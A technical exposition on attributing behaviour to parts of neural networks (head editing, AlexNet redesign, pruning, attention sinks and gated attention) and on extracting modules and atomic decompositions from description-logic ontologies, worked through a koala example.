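Researchers often edit a component, see the expected change, and take this as evidence that the component was responsible. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this inference can be misleading. They repeated an earlier experiment that made Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. That experiment used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to the output of each of those heads.

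The same procedure worked much better on the 16 chosen heads than on 16 random heads, where it often had no noticeable effect. This made the chosen heads look special at first, but the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so heads with poor probe accuracy may have received poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for each set of heads.

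Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits were as effective as the full training, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

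A powerful enough edit can thus produce a behaviour by changing parts of a network that had little to do with it before. The same concern applies to milder edits. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, find neurons that matter for a task in models that process images and text, then learn a multiplier for each one. This improved performance on all four tasks they tested, including answering questions about images and reading text in them. To show that the choice of neurons caused the improvement, one would have to compare them with random neurons whose multipliers were trained the same way.

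An engineer who only wants more truthful answers can use any head that works. But watching one head isn't a reliable way to monitor truthfulness, because a change elsewhere can alter the answers.

### Changing AlexNet after inspecting its filters

Findings about components can also influence how engineers design a network before training it. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus studied AlexNet, the image classifier that had won the leading image recognition competition the year before. To see what a filter responded to, they set all other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, which turned the remaining activation into a picture.

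The pictures revealed two problems. Most filters in the first layer responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few responded to patterns in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. AlexNet applied its first filters, each 11 pixels wide, at every fourth pixel. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width to 7 pixels, applied the filters at every second pixel, and retrained the network.

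The new filters were more distinctive, and the aliasing disappeared. The redesigned network's top five guesses missed the right label on 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Someone could have found the same settings by trial and error, but trying many widths and spacings would have been slow because training took about 12 days on one graphics processor. The pictures showed which settings to try and gave a reason to expect an improvement. This was more inspection than attribution, since Zeiler and Fergus did not need to know how much any one filter contributed to an answer.

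### Removing components with low scores

Engineers can also use importance scores to prune a network, which means making it smaller by removing the parts that score lowest. The main danger is removing both of two parts that can replace each other, such as n1 and n2 in the toy network, because both score zero. If an engineer removes only n1 and measures again, n2's score rises from 0 to 2. Pruning in small steps and recalculating the scores after each one therefore avoids some mistakes, but it takes more runs.

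Even when scores allow for redundancy, the lowest-scoring parts can still matter as a group, as Dixit and colleagues showed by removing low-scoring experts from Mixtral. A harmless removal doesn't by itself show that the scores were good, because removing a few random parts can be harmless too. A pruning method therefore needs to beat random removal of the same size.

Pruned networks can also learn to manage without the missing parts if they receive more training. Zeiler and Fergus tested an extreme version of this by removing whole layers from AlexNet and training each smaller network from scratch:

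| Layers removed | Right label missing from the top five guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 7 | 18.4% |
| 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from a network and measured the change in error. Layers 6 and 7 contained most of the parameters, yet removing layer 7 barely changed the error, and removing both raised it by 4.3 percentage points. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised it by 4.0 points. Removing all four raised it by 32 points, almost four times the sum of the increases from removing each pair. They concluded that a minimum depth mattered more to the network than any particular layer.

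Training AlexNet without layer 7 shows whether a network needs such a layer at all, which is what a designer wants to know. Ablating the layer in the trained AlexNet would instead show how much the finished network relies on it. The experiment requires no importance scores, but scores are useful here if they can help identify which removals are worth testing by retraining.

### Attention sinks and gated attention

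Many transformers put much of their attention on the first token, even when it carries no useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. One explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no output from the head would be useful. The head's output can still be close to zero if nearly all the weight is on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

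Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the head can only approach this state. If 100 other tokens each have a raw score of 0, the sink's score must be ln(99,900) ≈ 11.5 for it to receive 99.9% of the weight, and about 13.8 for it to receive 99.99%. Training can therefore keep pushing the scores up.

Storing a network's activations as 8-bit integers saves memory and computation, but allows only 256 possible values. A few enormous activations stretch the range and leave too few values for the rest. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) linked these outliers to attention heads that had learned to do nothing. It therefore proposed two changes that make it easier for a head to do nothing: a clipped softmax that can produce exact zeros, and a gate that can shut off the head's output. Models trained with either change had much smaller outliers and performed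 about as well as before, sometimes better, and their activations could be stored as 8-bit integers without extra work.

Gates later proved useful for other reasons. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention, in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The best one multiplies each head's output Y, number by number, by a gate calculated from the current token's vector X:

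Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Here W is a learned matrix, and σ, the same function as in mask learning, keeps each gate between 0 and 1. This design reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 6.026 to 5.761.

It would be easy to conclude that the model improved because the sink disappeared. The other variants suggest otherwise:

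| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |

Gates that can't fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still produced 48% of the improvement in perplexity. Gates shared by all heads produced 85% of it, although the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way the best gate puts a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one and, depending on the input, shuts off much of the output. Just normalising each head's output, which also adds a nonlinear step, lowered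 perplexity to 5.847.

Extra parameters don't explain the result. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head added just 1.6 million parameters and worked nearly as well as the best gate.

Qiu and colleagues studied the sink after comparing the designs, to understand why the gates helped. So they didn't need to know about sinks to find this design, although sinks may explain one of its benefits. When they extended the models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ordinary one scored 31.7. They suggest that the ordinary model relied on its sink to adjust its attention and couldn't adapt when the method for encoding positions changed, but they have no rigorous explanation.

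Later work supports the idea that a gate can take over a sink's function. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates for each head or each number removed the sinks only when the gates depended on the current input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that removing normalisation eliminates the outliers but makes the model worse or its training less stable. An engineer who removed the outliers as a defect, without providing a substitute, could therefore damage the network.

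Sinks and outliers can also occur separately. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a model with a stronger sink than usual but much smaller activations. The paper's methods reached about the same training loss as gated attention, which needs more memory for its additional matrix. An engineer who wants 8-bit storage may therefore be able to remove the outliers and keep the sink.

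## Extracting the axioms relevant to a set of terms

Most axioms in a large ontology have no bearing on any one conclusion. For example, someone who wants to know why an ontology entails that every koala eats food can ignore the axioms about granite. A module is a smaller set of axioms that entails the same statements about a chosen set of terms as the full ontology does. It resembles a circuit in a neural network, but researchers don't have to measure its faithfulness by experiment, because the usual extraction method has been proven to preserve all of these entailments.

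### What a module has to preserve

The names of interest form a signature, written Σ. A subset M of an ontology O is a module for Σ if, for every axiom α that uses only names in Σ,

M entails α exactly when O entails α

Logicians then call O a conservative extension of M, because the axioms outside M add no new conclusions about Σ. Entailment is monotonic, so O entails everything that M does, and one only has to check that M entails every conclusion about Σ that O does.

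For the koala ontology and the signature {Koala, eats, Food}, a module must preserve the conclusion Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food. Both {A1, A4} and {A1, A2, A5} preserve it, so both are modules. Neither contains a smaller module, so an ontology can have several minimal modules for the same signature.

A minimal module can also mislead someone who is debugging. For the signature {Marsupial, eats, Food}, A4 is a module by itself. An editor who saw only A4 might delete it to remove the conclusion that marsupials eat food, without realizing that A2 and A5 together also entail it. For debugging, a module should contain every justification of the conclusions about Σ, which here means A2, A4 and A5.

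Minimal modules are also hard to find. Even a signature of three names allows infinitely many statements, because descriptions can be nested without limit (things that eat something that eats food, and so on). *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (Armas Romero, Kaminski and colleagues, 2014) reviews how hard the problem is for EL, a simple description logic in which reasoners can check single entailments quickly. Checking whether a subset is a module can take exponential time. A stricter definition requires that any interpretation that makes M true can be made to satisfy O by changing only the names outside Σ. The problem is then undecidable even for EL, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

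### Locality and the extraction loop

In practice, programs extract modules that may be larger than necessary but are quick to find. They test each axiom separately for locality. An axiom is ⊥-local for a signature if it becomes trivially true when we treat every class outside the signature as having no members and every property outside it as relating nothing to anything. The symbol ⊥ stands for the empty class.

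If the signature is {Koala}, A2 ("every marsupial is an animal") is local because it is trivially true when there are no marsupials. A1 ("every koala is a marsupial") is not local because, when there are no marsupials, it implies that there are no koalas, which isn't trivially true.

The extraction loop has three steps:

1. **Start.** Begin with an empty module.
2. **Test.** Test each remaining axiom against the names in Σ and the names in the module so far. Add the axioms that are not local.
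3. **Repeat.** Stop when a round adds nothing.

For the signature {Koala}, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Names to test against | Axioms added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Koala | A1 |
| 2 | Koala, Marsupial | A2, A3, A4 |
| 3 | Koala, Marsupial, Animal, hasPart, Pouch, eats, Food | A5 |
| 4 | The same | None |

A6 stays out because the name Granite never enters the module, so "all granite is rock" remains trivially true. A program can add each axiom as soon as it fails the test, and the order of testing doesn't affect the result.

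If the ontology entails a statement α whose names all occur in Σ or in the finished module M, then M entails α too. To prove this, suppose that M doesn't entail α. Then some interpretation makes M true and α false. We can change this interpretation so that every name that occurs in neither Σ nor M is interpreted as empty. M stays true and α stays false, because they don't contain those names. Every axiom outside M is local, so it is now true as well. The whole ontology is then true while α is false, so the ontology doesn't entail α either.

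The same argument applies to a single justification as to the whole ontology. If part of a justification lay outside M, the part inside would not entail α, and interpreting the other names as empty would make the whole justification true and α false. M must therefore contain every justification of α.

The module for {Koala} also contains A3, "every marsupial has a pouch", although A3 belongs to no justification of Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food. The loop uses only the signature, not the conclusion being explained, and A3 is needed to conclude that koalas have pouches. A module therefore narrows the search for responsible axioms, but some of the axioms in it may not be responsible.

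Even the empty set meets the definition of a module for {Koala}, since the ontology entails nothing informative that uses only that name. The loop preserves more than the definition requires. *Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL* (Haifani, Koopmann et al., 2022) proves that in EL the ⊥-module for a class such as Koala keeps every conclusion of the form "every koala is a D", whatever names D contains. The user therefore doesn't have to guess that eats and Food will matter.

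### Reading the other names as everything

In the opposite test, each class outside the signature is assumed to contain every object, and each property outside it to relate every object to every object. An axiom that is trivially true under these assumptions is ⊤-local. The loop is otherwise the same.

For the signature {Animal}, A2 is not ⊤-local, because replacing Marsupial with ⊤ would make it mean that everything is an animal. Adding A2 brings Marsupial into the signature, so A1 must be added too. The resulting ⊤-module, {A1, A2}, covers the classes below Animal, whereas the ⊥-module for Koala covers those above Koala.

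The two kinds of module are useful together when an expected conclusion, such as "every professor is a researcher", doesn't follow from an ontology. Haifani and colleagues look for axioms to add that would make it follow. Their theorem prover can't handle large ontologies, so they keep only the axioms relevant to the two classes. They show that the ⊥-module for the first class and the ⊤-module for the second are together enough to find all the solutions they want. Extraction doesn't always shrink the problem enough for the prover. In one group of 1,805 problems from biomedical ontologies, the prover completed its search within the time limit in only 57% of cases, and the number of axioms left after extraction explained most of the failures.

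Alternating the two tests gives smaller modules. The program extracts the ⊥-module, extracts the ⊤-module from the result, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The outcome is the ⊤⊥*-module. For {Koala, eats, Food}, it develops as follows:

- The ⊥ step keeps A1 to A5.
- The ⊤ step first keeps A4 and A5. With Marsupial or Animal read as everything, they would mean that everything eats food.
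- A4 and A5 bring in the names Marsupial and Animal, so A1 and A2 are no longer local and the step keeps them too.
- A3 drops out. With hasPart and Pouch read as everything, every object has a pouch, so A3 is trivially true.

Another round changes nothing. The result, {A1, A2, A4, A5}, contains exactly the axioms in the two justifications. For {Koala} alone, the same procedure returns the empty set, because the ⊤ step discards everything that the ⊥ step kept. Someone who uses nested modules to investigate a conclusion must therefore extract them for all the names in that conclusion.

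Nested modules can still contain unnecessary axioms. Suppose an editor adds the synonym Food ≡ Nourishment, meaning the two classes have the same members. If Nourishment is read as empty or as everything, Food has to be read the same way. The axiom therefore fails both locality tests and enters the module, even though it doesn't affect any conclusion about koalas, eating and food.

### Checking locality with and without a reasoner

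A program can test locality semantically or syntactically. The semantic test asks a reasoner whether the axiom must be true once the outside names are empty. This is exact, but for expressive ontologies it can be slow. The syntactic test looks only at the axiom's form, using rules such as these:

- A class name outside the signature is empty.
- "C and D" is empty if C is empty or D is empty.
- ∃R.C is empty if R is outside the signature or C is empty.
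- "Not C" is everything if C is empty.

C ⊑ D passes the syntactic test if the rules show that C is empty or D is everything. Researchers call axioms that pass this test "⊥-local" and those that pass the semantic test "∅-local". Every axiom that passes the syntactic test also passes the semantic one, so syntactic modules are safe. But the syntactic test can miss a semantically local axiom, which then enters the module unnecessarily.

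Del Vescovo and colleagues measured how often this happens. An ontology with m names has 2ᵐ possible signatures, so they drew 400 at random for each of their 156 ontologies, including each name with probability ½. They also used the signature of each individual axiom, since every module is either one of the modules the axiom signatures produce or a union of several.

In 151 of the 156 ontologies, the two tests never disagreed about an axiom or a module. If 400 random signatures produce no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of signatures drawn in the same way would produce any. However, the random signatures contained between 422 and 509 names in an ontology with 915, while someone investigating one conclusion might use two or three. The signatures of single axioms are closer to that size, and they produced no disagreement in these 151 ontologies either.

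For the largest ontology, with 9,629 axioms, extracting a syntactic module took between 27 and 169 milliseconds. Semantic extraction took 2.7 times as long on average, and up to six times as long. Semantic extraction was therefore feasible, but the extra time brought no benefit in these 151 ontologies.

Two kinds of axiom caused the differences in the other five ontologies. The simpler kind states that a property is the inverse of its own inverse, which is always true. The syntactic test doesn't detect this when the property is in the signature. Two ontologies each contained about 30 such axioms, but only in versions to which someone had added inferred statements. With a small addition to its rules, the test could detect them.

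The other kind is a definition that becomes contradictory when a name it uses is empty. One ontology defines MaleStudentWith3Daughters as a male student who has exactly three children, all of them female. If Female is empty, nobody can meet this definition, because the three children would have to belong to an empty class. If the signature contains neither Female nor the defined class, both are treated as empty, so both sides of the definition are empty and the axiom is trivially true. The syntactic test misses this because it examines the conditions separately, and each can be met on its own. Even when Female is empty, "all children are female" is true of someone without children.

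An unnecessary axiom can also bring in others, because its names are added to the set against which the remaining axioms are tested. In the Tambis ontology, which has 592 axioms and 11 definitions of this kind, the two modules differed by 2 to 11 axioms for 229 of the 400 random signatures, and by 4 to 41 axioms for 191 of the signatures taken from single axioms.

Del Vescovo and colleagues conclude that the faster test approximates the slower one well. Their results support this for ⊥-modules, but they did not compare nested modules. Agreement between the tests also doesn't show that either gives a module close to the minimum, since both would keep an unneeded synonym axiom such as Food ≡ Nourishment.

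### Smaller modules that preserve less

Locality-based modules satisfy the stricter definition, which many users don't need. Armas Romero and colleagues reduce the size by letting the user choose which kinds of conclusion to preserve. Their method translates the ontology into Datalog, a language of if–then rules that a program can apply until no new facts appear. For {Koala, eats, Food}, a version that preserves the answers to database queries works like this:

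1. **Translate.** Replace each "some" with a fixed object. A4 becomes "if x is a marsupial, then x eats f, and f is food". A5 becomes a similar rule for animals with another object, g.
2. **Start.** Create an object k that belongs to every class in the signature and is related to itself by every property in it.
3. **Apply the rules.** A1 makes k a marsupial and A2 makes it an animal. A3 gives it a pouch. A4 implies that k eats f, and A5 that k eats g.
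4. **Trace back.** Keep every axiom used to derive a fact whose class or property is in the signature. "k eats f" depends on A1 and A4, and "k eats g" on A1, A2 and A5.

The result is {A1, A2, A4, A5}, the same as the nested module. Another version preserves only conclusions of the form "every A is a B", where A and B are names in the signature. No such conclusion links Koala and Food, so this version returns the empty set, which does not entail that koalas eat food.

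Armas Romero and colleagues compared the methods on four large ontologies. These are the average sizes for 400 signatures, each taken from a single axiom. The signatures have two or three names on average. Sizes are measured in rules because the researchers first rewrote every axiom as rules.

| | Fly Anatomy | SNOMED | Gene Ontology | BioModels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ontology | 19,830 | 112,833 | 145,083 | 462,120 |
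| Nested locality module | 219 | 233 | 1,437 | 963 |
| Datalog, stricter definition | 215 | 233 | 1,431 | 955 |
| Datalog, query answers | 109 | 123 | 267 | 447 |
| Datalog, "every A is a B" only | 8 | 15 | 103 | 105 |

With the stricter definition, the Datalog method reduces module size by less than 2%, so nearly all the reduction comes from preserving fewer kinds of conclusion. That trade-off can be worthwhile in debugging, because each version keeps all the justifications for the kinds of conclusion it covers. Someone who asks why the Gene Ontology places one class under another could search about 100 rules instead of more than 1,400. Extraction took between half a second and five seconds on average, about as long as for locality-based modules.

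These modules can also be larger than necessary. The translation treats "A or B" as if both were true, so it can derive facts that don't follow from the ontology and keep the axioms used to derive them. The version for query answers would also keep the synonym for Food. Armas Romero and colleagues couldn't measure how much larger their modules were than necessary, because methods for finding minimal modules existed only for the stricter definition and for restricted logics.

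Module size also depends heavily on the signature. For random signatures of about 210 names from BioModels, the nested modules contained 62,897 rules on average, or 14% of the ontology. The modules for query answers still contained 16,905.

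## Dividing an ontology into atoms

A module covers one set of names. Someone who maintains an ontology may also want to know which axioms belong together regardless of the names chosen. Comparing all the ontology's modules would show this, but there are usually far too many to list. Atomic decomposition gives the same information by extracting one module per axiom.

### The number of modules

The six axioms about koalas and granite contain nine names, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible signatures. Extracting the ⊥-module for each one gives only eight different results:

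| ⊥-module | Signatures that produce it |
|---|---|
| {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6} | 128 |
| {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5} | 128 |
| {A2, A3, A4, A5, A6} | 64 |
| {A2, A3, A4, A5} | 64 |
| {A5, A6} | 32 |
| {A5} | 32 |
| {A6} | 32 |
| The empty set | 32 |

Trying signatures at random is therefore an inefficient way to find modules. Half of all signatures contain Koala, and each of these produces one of the two largest modules. The method becomes less efficient as the ontology gets larger, because the number of signatures that lead to a single module can be exponential in the number of names in it. The largest ontology that Del Vescovo and colleagues tested has 9,221 names, so its number of possible signatures has 2,776 digits.

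Even without the repetition, there can be too many modules to list. Suppose an ontology consists of 100 axioms like A6, no two of which share a name, and each makes one class a subclass of another. Every subset of these axioms is a module, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ modules, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the 100 axioms instead form a chain (every C1 is a C2, every C2 is a C3, and so on), there are only 101 ⊥-modules, because a module that contains one axiom also contains all the later ones. Real ontologies seem to be closer to the first case. According to Del Vescovo and colleagues, experiments published in 2010 and 2011 suggest that the number of modules generally grows exponentially with the size of the ontology.

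### Genuine modules

Many modules are only unions of smaller ones. The ⊥-module for {Animal, Granite} is {A5, A6}, the union of a module about animals and a module about rocks. A genuine module is a non-empty module that is not a union of smaller modules. The koala ontology has four: {A5}, {A6}, {A2, A3, A4, A5} and {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5}. The last is genuine, although it contains two of the others, because no smaller module contains A1.

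An ontology never has more genuine modules than axioms. The proof depends on the fact that any module containing an axiom α also contains the whole module for α's signature.

This is because the extraction loop stops only when every axiom outside M is local for the starting signature plus all the names in M, which include α's names. An axiom that is local for a set of names is also local for any smaller set, since it is true whatever the dropped names mean, including when they are empty. A loop that starts from α's names alone therefore never adds an axiom from outside M.

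If α is not trivially true, the module for its signature is thus the smallest module that contains α. This means that every module is the union of the modules for its axioms' signatures. A genuine module is not a union of smaller ones, so it must be the module for one of its axioms' signatures. An ontology with n axioms therefore has at most n genuine modules.

Conversely, the module for α's signature is never a union of smaller modules. If it were, one of those smaller modules would contain α. That module would then contain the whole module for α's signature, so it could not be smaller.

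### Atoms and the order between them

An atom is a maximal set of axioms that always occur together: every module contains either all of them or none. One atom depends on another if every module that contains the first also contains the second. Both definitions refer to all modules, but a program needs only the genuine ones:

1. **Extract.** Extract the module for each axiom's signature.
2. **Group.** Put axioms with equal modules into the same atom.
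3. **Order.** Let one atom depend on another if its module contains the other's module.

Grouping works because two axioms have equal modules exactly when each belongs to the smallest module that contains the other. For the koala ontology, the first step gives these ⊥-modules:

| Axiom | Signature | ⊥-module |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Koala, Marsupial | {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5} |
| A2 | Marsupial, Animal | {A2, A3, A4, A5} |
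| A3 | Marsupial, hasPart, Pouch | {A2, A3, A4, A5} |
| A4 | Marsupial, eats, Food | {A2, A3, A4, A5} |
| A5 | Animal, eats, Food | {A5} |
| A6 | Granite, Rock | {A6} |

A2, A3 and A4 have the same module, so the atoms are {A1}, {A2, A3, A4}, {A5} and {A6}. The atom about koalas depends on the one about marsupials, which depends on the one about animals. {A6} doesn't depend on any other atom, and no other atom depends on it. An atom together with everything it depends on forms a genuine module, so the atoms and their order record all the genuine modules without storing any axiom twice.

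The definitions also determine an ontology's atoms uniquely, so every program that uses the same kind of module must find the same ones. Two searches for a circuit in a neural network, by contrast, can return sets with few connections in common.

A trivially true axiom, such as "every koala is a koala", is local for every signature under the semantic locality test, which uses a reasoner. It therefore belongs to no module and no atom under that test, and a program can recognise it because it is missing from the module for its own signature. The faster syntactic test, which checks only an axiom's form, classifies this axiom as non-local whenever Koala is in the signature, so the axiom enters modules and becomes part of an atom.

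Other axioms belong to every module. For example, "everything is a physical object" fails the ⊥-locality test even when the signature is empty, because it becomes false when no physical objects exist. All such axioms form a single atom, even if they concern unrelated subjects, and every other atom depends on it. An editor can ignore these dependencies when looking for connections between topics.

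### Combinations of atoms that are not modules

Every module is a union of atoms, and a module that contains an atom also contains everything that atom depends on. In the koala ontology, every union that meets this condition is a module. The chain of three atoms allows four choices (none, the last, the last two or all three), and each can be combined with {A6} or not, which gives eight modules.

In other ontologies, the condition can also allow unions that are not modules. Take three axioms:

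- Every student is a person.
- Every employee is a person.
- Everyone who is both a student and an employee is a working student.

The ⊥-module for {Student} contains only the first axiom, and the ⊥-module for {Employee} contains only the second. The third axiom, about working students, is local in both cases, because nobody can be both a student and an employee if one of the two classes is empty. Each axiom is an atom, and the third depends on the other two.

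The first two axioms together meet the condition, but they are not a module. Between them they contain the names Student and Employee, so the third axiom is no longer local and the loop adds it. This ontology has four modules, but five unions of its atoms meet the condition, so counting such unions gives only an upper limit on the number of modules.

### The cost of a decomposition

A decomposition takes one extraction per axiom. Excluding the locality tests, the time for one extraction grows at most with the cube of the combined size of the ontology and the signature. The time for a whole decomposition therefore grows at most with roughly the fourth power, so doubling the size of an ontology could multiply the time by 16.

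At the speeds measured in 2012 for syntactic ⊥-modules of the ontology with 9,629 axioms, all 9,629 extractions would take between 4 and 27 minutes. For an ontology with 100,000 axioms, extractions of one second each would take about 28 hours in total, but the extractions are independent, so several computers can share the work.

A program can also save time by reusing results. Once it has extracted the module for A1, it can find the modules for A2 to A5 by searching only within that module, because the smallest module containing each of these axioms lies inside it. This saves little time in the koala ontology, where the search skips only A6, but it can save a lot in an ontology with many separate topics.

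The 2012 tests left out ontologies with more than 10,000 axioms because testing them would have taken too long. Nearly all the ontologies tested came from BioPortal, an online library of biomedical ontologies. Vendetti, Harris and colleagues (2025) reported in *BioPortal* that the library held 1,549 ontologies with about 15.3 million classes in March 2025. The average was nearly 9,900 classes per ontology, more than the number of names in the largest ontology tested in 2012, although a few huge ontologies may account for much of this average.

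### Atoms from the syntactic and the semantic test

The syntactic locality test sometimes keeps axioms that the semantic test leaves out. This can merge two atoms but never split one. If two axioms always occur together in semantic modules, each belongs to the semantic module for the other's signature. The syntactic module for that signature contains the semantic one, so the two axioms always occur together in syntactic modules too.

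Since the atoms depend only on the modules for the axioms' signatures, the comparison by Del Vescovo and colleagues also shows how often the choice of test can matter. In 151 of their 156 ontologies, the two tests gave the same ⊥-module for every axiom's signature, so they also give the same atoms in the same order. The other five ontologies gave these results:

| Ontology | Axioms | Axiom signatures with different modules |
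|---|---|---|
| Software Ontology | 3,446 | 3,446 |
| Experimental Factor Ontology | 6,008 | 128 |
| Tambis | 592 | 191 |
| miniTambis | 170 | 26 |
| Koala (not the six-axiom example) | 42 | 0 |

The modules differed for every axiom in the Software Ontology, but only because of the trivially true statements about inverse properties. These statements also account for all the extra axioms in the Experimental Factor Ontology. Deleting them from the syntactic atoms leaves the semantic atoms, with the same dependencies between them.

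The differences in Tambis and miniTambis matter more, because some of the extra axioms do contain information about the subject. If the syntactic module for an axiom includes such an extra axiom, the first appears to depend on the second even though the semantic test finds no dependency. If each axiom wrongly appears to depend on the other, their two atoms merge into one. The published figures don't show how many atoms merge. Koala is unaffected, so the faster test gives the right ⊥-atoms for at least 152 of the 156 ontologies.

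### Faster extraction and safer deletions

Once a program has the atoms, it can extract later modules in larger steps. When an axiom fails the locality test, the program can add the axiom's genuine module all at once, because any module that contains the axiom must contain that whole module. For the signature {Koala}, the ordinary loop needs three rounds to collect A1 to A5. With the atoms, the program adds all five as soon as A1 fails the test. It still has to test the remaining axioms against the new names. For example, if an editor adds "every undergraduate is a student" to the ontology about students and employees, then for the signature {Undergraduate, Employee}, the axiom about working students is local only until the new axiom brings in the name Student.

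The order between atoms also shows how far the effects of deleting an axiom could spread. If the module for a signature doesn't contain an axiom, deleting that axiom doesn't change the module, so the deletion can't change any conclusion that uses only names in the signature.

Deleting A1 from the koala ontology cannot affect any conclusion about marsupials, pouches, animals or food unless the conclusion also mentions koalas. Deleting A5 might affect conclusions about marsupials and koalas as well as animals in general, because two other atoms depend on it. Deleting A6 can only affect conclusions that mention granite. An editor can work this out by hand for six axioms, but in an ontology with thousands, they can use the decomposition to find which parts need checking.

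This guarantee covers only deletions. Rewriting or adding an axiom can connect atoms that were separate, so the program has to extract the affected modules again.

### Different kinds of module

The division into atoms also depends on whether the program treats names outside the signature as empty (⊥), treats them as everything (⊤), or alternates the two (⊤⊥*). The three kinds of module divide the koala ontology differently:

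| Kind of module | Atoms | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | {A1}, {A2, A3, A4}, {A5}, {A6} | {A1} on {A2, A3, A4}, which depends on {A5} |
| ⊤ | {A1}, {A2}, {A3}, {A4, A5}, {A6} | {A4, A5} on {A2}; {A2} and {A3} on {A1} |
| ⊤⊥* | Six atoms of one axiom each | {A4} on {A2} and {A5} |

(The table leaves out dependencies that follow from others, such as that of {A1} on {A5} in the first row.)

With ⊥-modules, A1 depends on the axioms about marsupials, because what holds of marsupials also holds of koalas. With ⊤-modules, the axioms about marsupials depend on A1, because a ⊤-module for a class includes the axioms about its subclasses. Neither direction is more correct, so interpreting an arrow between two atoms requires knowing which kind of module produced it.

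The nested modules give the finest division here and leave only one dependency. A4, which states that every marsupial eats some food, depends on A2 and A5, which together entail it. A5 doesn't depend on A4, because the other axioms don't entail that every animal eats food.

Nested modules therefore seem the best choice for studying single conclusions, but they are less useful for other purposes. For example, an editor who wants to see everything in the ontology about koalas needs the ⊥-module, because the nested module for A1's signature contains only A1.

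Some axioms affect one kind of module much more than another. For example, the axiom "no koala is a rock" belongs to a ⊥-module only if the signature or the module contains both Koala and Rock. It belongs to every ⊤-module, because the axiom is false if everything is both a koala and a rock. If an ontology has 200 such axioms, all 200 fall into one ⊤-atom, even if some concern animals and others furniture.

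### How the wording of axioms changes the atoms

Two ontologies that entail the same statements can have different atoms. With ⊤-modules, A2 (marsupials are animals) and A3 (marsupials have pouches) belong to separate atoms. If an editor replaces them with the single axiom "every marsupial is an animal that has a pouch", the ontology still entails the same statements, but no decomposition can separate the two facts, because atoms contain only whole axioms.

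Redundant axioms can also merge atoms. Suppose someone adds the axiom "every animal eats some food or is a marsupial". A5 already entails this axiom, so it adds no new conclusions. But the new axiom is not ⊥-local for the signature {Animal, eats, Food}, so it enters the module for A5 and brings in the name Marsupial. A2, A3 and A4 then enter too. The atoms {A2, A3, A4} and {A5} merge with the new axiom into a single atom of five axioms.

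With ⊥- and ⊤-modules, adding an axiom cannot split an atom. Each old module stays the same or grows, so axioms that belonged to each other's modules still do. An editor who wants a finer division can therefore look for redundant axioms to remove. Inferences that someone has added to the original axioms are worth checking first. Such additions are the source of the trivially true statements in the Software Ontology.

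### Very large atoms

A decomposition is of little use if most of the ontology ends up in one atom. For ⊥-modules, a graph shows how this happens when every axiom has the form "every A is a D", where A is a single class name and D combines names using only "and" and "some". The graph has an arrow from each class to every class that its axioms mention. The axioms about two classes belong to the same atom exactly when a path of arrows leads from each class to the other.

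In the koala ontology, arrows lead from Koala to Marsupial and from Marsupial to Animal, but none lead back, so each class that has axioms has its own atom. If an editor adds "every pouch is part of some marsupial", arrows lead both ways between Marsupial and Pouch, so the new axiom joins the atom {A2, A3, A4}.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose an anatomical ontology describes 500 body parts with two axioms each: every body has the part, and every such part is part of some body. All 500 parts are connected through Body, so the 1,000 axioms form one atom. Using ⊤-modules or nested modules also puts them all together. The decomposition then shows only that anyone who extracts one of these axioms must extract them all.

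Two ontologies in the 2012 tests, Galen and People, were already known for their unusually large ⊥-modules. The semantic test gave the same modules as the faster syntactic test, so using the faster test did not make them large. An ontology with large modules doesn't necessarily have large atoms. In the chain of 100 axioms, the largest module contains the whole ontology, but every atom contains a single axiom. Decomposing an ontology with large modules shows whether its atoms are also large, which can't be determined from module size alone.

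### Atoms and the cause of a conclusion

An atom shows which axioms a program must extract together, but not which of them led to a conclusion. The conclusion that every koala eats some food has two justifications (minimal sets of axioms that entail it), {A1, A4} and {A1, A2, A5}. The ⊥-atom {A2, A3, A4} contains A4 from the first, A2 from the second, and A3, which is in neither. Their Shapley values, which measure each axiom's share of the credit for the conclusion, are 1/12 for A2, 0 for A3 and 3/12 for A4.

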